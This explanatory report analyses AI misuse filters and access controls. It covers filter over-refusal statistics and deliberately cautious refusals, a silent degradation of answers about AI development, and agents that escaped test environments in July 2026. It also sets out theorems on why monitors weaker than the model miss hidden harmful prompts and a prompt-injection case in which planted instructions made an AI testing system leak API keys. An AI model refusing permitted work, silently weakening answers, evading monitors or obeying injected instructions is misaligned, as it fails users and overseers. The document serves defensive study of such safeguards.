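The Fable result seems to contradict Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which reports that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the same institute, found no universal jailbreak. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also reports more than 1,000 hours of testing without one. The result and these reports can all be true if the institute's method unlocked only some kinds of request, but CNAS doesn't specify how many kinds.

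Anthropic doesn't expect the record to last. It suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep them narrow or hard to develop and to catch them quickly. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Speed matters because if an expert spends seven hours developing a method and then publishes it, everyone else can copy it in minutes until the company notices and blocks it.

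### A million refusals for 950 catches

Even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, users send a billion requests, and one in a million is harmful. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would block 950 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
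|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 999,999 |
| Let through | 50 | 998,999,001 |

The filter stops 950 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 1,050 is harmful. The general formula is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{b \times c}{b \times c + (1 - b) \times f}$$

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Catching every harmful request would barely change the result. Halving f to 0.05 percent, the rate Anthropic measured for its 2026 system, would raise it to about one in 530. For half of all blocked requests to be harmful, f would have to fall to about one in a million.

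Whether a million refusals is too many depends on what the filter prevents. If each refusal wastes a minute, together they waste about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight people's working time for a year. That is a small loss if one of the 950 requests would have led to an epidemic, but a large one if they were all for slightly better spam. Companies therefore have better reasons to filter requests about biological weapons than requests for love letters.

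The figures also show why a single blocked request is poor evidence against the person who sent it, though repeated blocks are, in theory, better evidence. Suppose the billion requests come from 50 million users who send 20 each, and 50 of those users send only harmful ones. If the company reviews everyone with at least three blocked requests, it will find nearly all 50 misusers and only about 56 honest people.

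This works only if the filter's mistakes fall on honest users at random, but they fall more often on people like virologists, who ask about viruses all day. If 50,000 of the honest users are biologists and the filter blocks 5 percent of their requests, nearly 3,800 of them would have at least three blocked requests, and the 50 misusers would be hard to find among them.

### Who gets refused

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately cautious filters and acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic explained in August that it wanted to release the model while it refined the filter, rather than hold the model back. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. The company promised to reduce the false alarms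 and to exempt approved biologists.

In computer security, a filter may hamper the people who protect everyone else. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, apparently because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for all customers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, objected in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. She argued that defenders need AI to fix flaws, explain why the fixes matter and test whether they work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

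Her argument applies to dual-use work such as finding software flaws. A stricter filter there may reduce security overall if attackers can find the same flaws with another model while defenders accept the refusal. The argument doesn't show that every cyber filter is a mistake, because a filter against writing ransomware blocks few honest uses.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a new cyber filter that it says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that the model's successor, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its filters are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. The company accepts more false alarms on its strongest models because a dangerous request that gets past their filters could do more harm.

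Anthropic softens these refusals by passing most blocked questions to its next most capable model, which may answer them. A student with an innocent question about cell biology then gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. The user also sees a notice of the switch.

Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which deliberately weakened the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Notifying users also shows attackers which requests trigger the filter, so there is a trade-off. But silence would be hard to defend in biology or security, where an honest user might rely on a bad answer without knowing that the company had made it worse.

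### What the theorems rule out

Better training can reduce a filter's mistakes but can't remove all of them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) argues that this limit holds in principle. It distinguishes rules about an answer's form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about its meaning. A filter can check a simple rule about form completely, but judging meaning can be undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right verdict in every case.

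Suppose an AI answers with a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To judge whether the program is dangerous, a filter has to determine whether the calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

The proof assumes that programs can run for any length of time and that the filter must never allow a harmful program or block a harmless one. A company can avoid the problem by blocking every program that its filter can't verify as harmless. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a filter that lets nothing harmful through, provided the company accepts more wrongful refusals.

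Glukhov and colleagues also point out that permitted answers can together reveal a forbidden one. Suppose a company's chatbot must not reveal anyone's salary but may give totals. A team of five earns 250,000 euros a year, and four of its members together earn 190,000. Both answers follow the rule, yet anyone can subtract one from the other and learn that the fifth member earns 60,000. To prevent this, the filter would need a record of everything the user has already learned, including from other accounts and other companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a security problem and use the usual methods for managing risk, instead of waiting for a better filter.

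Agents make dangerous answers harder to filter because they produce long series of small steps. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that filters rely on harmful intent being visible in a single request or answer, and it wasn't visible in the small jobs that GTG-1002 gave to Claude.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine a different weakness, which is that a filter has less time to think than the model it guards. It has to be cheaper to run, or the company might as well use the filter as its model. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a long time to open. The classic version hides the message behind the number

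$$x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where N is the product of two large prime numbers. Whoever knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts.

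They also prove that for any model there can be a second one whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires harm that isn't apparent from the text, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The theorem applies more naturally to slanted advice than to the recipe for a known poison, which a chemist would recognise.

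These results depend on assumptions about cryptography that most experts accept but nobody has proved. They also show only that unfilterable models can exist, not that today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real threats before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that specialists had thought was only of theoretical interest.

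The theorems' most important assumption for Anthropic's newest design is that the filter has no access to the model's internal values, because a probe does have that access. Once a model has solved a time-lock puzzle, the result should be somewhere among those values, where a probe could read it without repeating the computation. Nobody has proved that a probe would recognise the result, but the theorems don't rule this out.

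Ball and colleagues also apply their argument to the plan to monitor agents with Scientist AI. They argue that a monitor less intelligent than the agent will miss some dangerous requests, and that nobody would need the untrusted agent if the monitor were equally intelligent. The second claim is less convincing, because a company might still want one system to act and another to judge.

### The value of a filter that leaks

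None of the theorems gives a failure rate, and a filter that sometimes fails can still make misuse slower and less reliable. Some ways around a filter also damage the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on the older filters. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and the other cut it to 32 percent. They warn that other attacks might do less damage.

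An unreliable answer hurts a novice most. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of many steps, in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If every step needs such an answer, the chance of getting them all is

$$0.6^k$$

where k is the number of steps. A beginner who needs help with ten steps succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time, while a trained biologist who needs help with one succeeds 60 percent of the time. The model is deliberately simple. It treats the steps as independent, and the formula allows only one try at each. Someone who can keep trying will do better, though a beginner may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

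Filters also push people towards weaker models, as they did with the bird flu researcher. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a case of distillation, involved the heavily filtered Fable and Mythos models. A misuser who settles for a weaker model still gets some help, but loses whatever extra help the strongest model would have given.

This advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that they lag four to eight months behind the leading systems. It argues that strong filters on those systems can still give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. A software company, for example, could use those months to fix the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find.

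## Limiting access to verified users

Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026. The company judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided not to sell the model to the public, but let selected organisations use it through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a model as capable.

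### Who received Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic expected its partners to share what they learned where they could. It offered up to $100 million in credits towards the cost, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

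Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is better evidence than the total because it counts only flaws that Firefox's own developers fixed.

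### Faster finding, slow repairs

Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted the following results from Mythos and other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
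| Known to be patched | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says people can't check, report and repair flaws as fast as the models find them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had pointed out in May that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. That explanation is weaker now, although new reports are still arriving, which keeps the share of patched flaws down.

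Anthropic has answered part of the objection by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the finding's full description. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the text. The hash doesn't show whether a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about unpublished flaws.

Slow repairs matter because the head start is temporary. Defenders close a flaw in time only if

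$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < L$$

where each t is the time one stage takes and L is the time until attackers have a similar model. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected many rivals to have one within 6 to 12 months. Suppose L is nine months, and finding a flaw takes one month, checking and reporting it three, fixing it one and getting users to install the fix three. Defenders finish with a month to spare. If a backlog adds two months to the checking, they finish a month late, and finding the flaw in a day instead of a month still wouldn't quite make up for it. At this point, paying more people to check and fix flaws would probably protect more software than building a better model to find them.

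Thieves could also target the backlog, which would give them flaws to exploit without needing Mythos to find them. The figures imply that Anthropic and its security firms hold up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws that they haven't reported, though maintainers already know about some of them.

### Defenders first

The idea behind Glasswing is called differential access. Its supporters argue that strict cyber filters can hurt defenders more than attackers, so they want developers to help defenders get powerful tools as well as keep those tools from attackers.

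How freely a developer shares a capability should depend on how dangerous it is. If open-weight models already offer a similar capability, the developer can promote its own widely. The developer should give riskier capabilities only to users it has checked and continues to monitor. If a capability would give almost anyone the hacking power of a state, the developer should refuse access by default and make a few exceptions.

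Access should also depend on how many people rely on the user's security work and whether the user can keep the model safe. These criteria can conflict, since a small water company may serve a whole town but have nobody who could protect an account from theft. Differential access would help such a company through a security firm that serves many customers. In the strictest version, a government would keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

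OpenAI had begun checking users before Mythos appeared. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for defenders on 5 February. In April, the company added levels of access, with stricter checks for more powerful capabilities. Users at the highest level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. SecurityBrief reported that the programme was expanding to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos at the time.

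In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for code that demonstrates a known flaw in a web programming tool. The ordinary version refuses and offers a program that checks whether a system has the flaw, while a verified user gets the demonstration code.

### From one list to three tiers

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

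Anthropic also stopped treating Mythos as a wholly separate model. It said in June that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so customers who pass the check get the same model as those who don't, but with fewer refusals.

On 6 October, the company opened Mythos to applicants by expanding its verification programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

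| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on power grids or payment systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

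Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and, for the two higher tiers, confirm that they carry out background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier. Extortion remains forbidden in every tier, as do denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

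The programme relaxes only the cyber filters, so a verified security tester still can't get help with restricted biology. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Customers can also benefit from Mythos without being able to question it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, except that the product's designer chooses the question as well as the form of the answer, so the customer can't ask for an attack instead. But a list of flaws in somebody else's code would help an attacker, so the seller still has to check who owns the code being scanned.

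### The outsiders who got in

The limited release seems to have leaked on its first day. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos since 7 April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. The group got Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency (Tech Brew, 2026).

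Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each of n people has a chance q of letting an outsider in, then

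$$P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a leak, a team of 25 has a 2.5 percent risk, and a hundred such teams have a 92 percent risk. Anthropic's limits on team size therefore help only while the number of teams stays small, and the company wants that number to grow. Lindner's general point holds even though the formula treats people as equally careful and acting independently, which isn't true.

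Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could break in, China must already have done so. That is possible, but the group had an insider's help, and its success isn't evidence that anyone else got in. A leaked account does less lasting damage than a leaked model, because the company can close the account once it discovers the leak.

### Who decides, and who waits

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Security companies compete with one another, so an AI company can affect which of them succeed by choosing which to admit. It also makes money from those it admits. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but for now it decides who gets access and can withdraw that access if it sees activity that breaks its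 rules.

Letting a government decide who gets access wouldn't necessarily make access more dependable. The US order of 12 June that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, so defenders lost that model too. They could still use the company's other models. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls four days later, but Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners. A European power company that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have learned that another country's government could take it away without warning.

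For small defenders, the problem is getting access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the newer participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first participants by potential harm is sensible, since repairing a widely used program also protects small firms outside Glasswing. This approach does less for a clinic in a poor country that runs old software and has nobody to install the repairs, or whose weak point is a badly configured server that no large supplier will examine.

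The newer programmes reduce this problem but don't remove it. Individuals can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, and Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. But a volunteer may hesitate to accept terms like OpenAI's for verified access. If someone uses the customer's login in breach of those terms and harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. A large bank can probably bear that risk more easily than a two-person testing firm.

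Verification also reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its cyber programme, and its 30-day rule for Fable also applies to Mythos. A defender's questions can reveal its weak points, which makes the AI company's records valuable to an intruder. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control while automated checks continue. That would reduce the danger of keeping many customers' secrets in one place, although customers would still have to identify themselves.

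Even a perfect check on users loses its value once similar capabilities are available elsewhere. In Anthropic's own test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off already outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1, by 81.3 percent to 78.3 percent. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to ordinary customers and now relies on the safeguards to keep this capability from them. If a rival released an equally good model without safeguards, attackers could use that model and avoid the check.

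### When the account holder isn't the user

An identity check shows who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. Anthropic explains that criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing power, and that it also hides their identity because the activity appears under the owner's name. The activist who attacked political parties relied on stolen keys for a month.

The most serious problem with verified access is that a trusted customer's account can hide misuse. If a company loosens its filters for a hospital, it also loosens them for a thief using the hospital's account. Similarly, requests for attack code look less suspicious when they come from a security team. Checking customers more carefully also makes their accounts more valuable to thieves.

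Resellers can hide the real user without stealing from the AI company. They buy or collect accounts, pass customers' requests through them and replace any accounts that stop working. The AI company sees only the reseller's account. Resellers can also supply the false accounts that people use to copy a model's abilities in bulk.

Some resellers cheat their customers too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

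Programmes for verified users have tried to make stolen credentials less useful. Members of Anthropic's Defense tier must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have cut that period by at least two thirds. The limit wouldn't stop a thief who still has access to the victim's computer, since some of the malware Anthropic describes keeps sending new logins as the victim creates them.

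Checking a user's identity makes it easier to hold them responsible afterwards, but even a genuine identity doesn't show what they intend to do. In another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of the operators as computer science students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security at another. A similar applicant from a permitted country, with no known history of break-ins, might look like a promising young defender.

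### GTG-50020 and the unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, targeted the AI companies' suppliers. The actor had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, stealing about 26 gigabytes of data in one break-in and seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The actor then attacked a company that supplies services to the AI industry. The actor planted malicious instructions in the company's automated system for testing AI, causing it to reveal API keys for several AI providers. The actor switched to these keys to continue attacking the supplier and other targets. A further campaign repeated the successful attack, with small changes, against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

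The stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys belonged to its customers and that the actor never broke into Anthropic's systems.

This is some evidence that restricting access to a model can keep out a determined criminal, but only the company guarding the model has reported that the criminal failed. The Discord group reportedly succeeded with help from a contractor's employee, which suggests that a trusted person can be a greater weakness than a stolen key. GTG-50020 also collected accounts that had passed identity checks on other services, and captured checks that real people had completed. An AI company that uses the same kind of check should expect criminals to try this too.

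### Keeping a discovery secret

Restricting a discovery is harder than restricting a model. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had limited access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had told the US government about them and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

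The case for secrecy is the same as for Glasswing, because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it would help attackers before defenders. But an AI company can't make someone forget a mathematical idea by closing an account or replacing a key, and a short explanation might be enough for a specialist to reconstruct an attack without further help from the model.

Other researchers may find the same weakness independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her position is the stronger one if rivals are only months behind, because the companies can't know whether somebody else has already found what they are keeping secret. The companies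 could use the delay to tell the people who maintain the affected systems, who can't replace a weak method until they know about it.

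## Running AI on isolated networks, and governments as users

Someone who steals a verified customer's key can use the model from anywhere, because it runs on a service connected to the internet. Running the model on an isolated network removes that connection. The best-documented cases are on US government networks, where an AI company may be unable to see what its customer does with the model.

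### What isolation does and doesn't do

On a strictly isolated network, the model runs on machines in a guarded building, and staff use it from terminals on the same network. The organisation moves files in and out through a few controlled points, where software or a person inspects them, or through devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. It also limits who may work on the system, usually to people who have passed a background check. The US government keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy, such as SIPRNet for secret material and JWICS for top secret.

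Isolation works well against outsiders. A stolen API key is useless to someone who can't connect to the network, and a hacker who wants the model's parameters has to get into the building, recruit somebody inside or smuggle code through a transfer point. The agency's questions and documents also stay on its own network. But a copy of the parameters is on that network too, so their safety depends on the agency's security as well as the AI company's. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that their developers had meant to isolate.

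Even perfect isolation cannot stop an authorised user from using an AI to do harm. The Chinese security bureau that had Claude write briefings on dissidents abroad could have done the same work on a sealed network, where Anthropic could not have detected the work and banned the bureau.

### Claude on defence systems

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote the order in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025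 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, but those on Claude Gov are much weaker. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. To provide an update, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

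The department's usage policy was also looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce either ban. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, the company would probably have found out only if someone disclosed it.

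### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, reading one person's public posts is a small intrusion, but a model can do it for millions of people. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough yet, and a mistake could kill people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

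The department objected to a company having any say in the matter. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

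Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also feared that Anthropic might interfere. He wrote that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions media reports that the questioning concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

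Michael made a more practical complaint. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems.

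### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

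OpenAI considers its terms safer than Anthropic's because they don't rely on the contract alone. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is true of a weapon that has lost its data link, but a weapon with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

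The contract is also weaker than the red lines. It bars the AI system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a policy change might narrow the ban. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But the published wording specifies a version for only one policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for its testing requirements.

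On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, even with data the government has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. The clause looks much like Anthropic's ban, but it opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so the department could accept it as a restatement of its existing duties. Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond the law. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

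### What a provider can still see

If OpenAI's description is accurate, a provider can keep some oversight on a classified network by running its own filters there. Some businesses also limit what the provider can see. A hospital or law firm may want a service that keeps no records of requests, so that nobody can later steal or subpoena them.

| Arrangement | Can the provider block a request? | Can it review past requests? |
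|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, sold to the public | Yes | Yes, for 30 days |
| Service that keeps no record | Yes, with a live filter | No |
| OpenAI's models on classified networks | Yes, according to OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't specify |
| Claude Gov | Only by training the model to refuse | No |

Records are especially important for detecting surveillance, because the harm often depends on the number of requests. An official who asks for a summary of one person's posts may be checking a job applicant, but ten thousand such requests in a month look like mass surveillance. A filter can't count the requests if the service deletes each one after answering it.

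Claude Gov's risk scores can still work against a rogue officer, because the officer's superiors have a reason to check them. If the superiors ordered the surveillance, only an independent inspector, court or legislature that knew to ask for the scores could use them against the superiors.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations. Lin provisionally blocked one in March and struck it down on 27 August. That designation rested on a procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version, and Lin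 answered that many other suppliers could do the same.

Joel Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rested on a 2018 law, which the majority read as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote switch. The court replied that the department needs new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. According to Reuters'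 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the prospect that restricted models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

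The majority accepted Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts don't contradict each other on what counts as a supply chain risk. But they differ on the government's motive. The appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

The worry about future versions is technically sound, but it doesn't explain well why the department treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI. OpenAI says its filters run while the department uses the models, and that it can update those filters. The department agreed to this arrangement, even though it gives OpenAI more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The NSA, which is part of the department, had also reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos by about April.

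On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

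### A contract the company can't check

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have enforced its two bans if the department had broken them. A customer who thinks only of costs will keep to a ban if

$$q \times L > G$$

where q is the chance that the company discovers a breach, L is what the customer then loses and G is what it gains from the forbidden use. Suppose the use is worth $10 million to an agency, and replacing the model would cost $100 million. If the company discovers half of all breaches, the expected loss is $50 million and the agency obeys. If the agency runs the model on its own network and the company discovers one breach in 50, the expected loss is $2 million and the agency has a reason to cheat.

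A state can also keep L low. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke it, but Hegseth had already pointed out that the department could choose from many vendors. A government can also make enforcement expensive for the company. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

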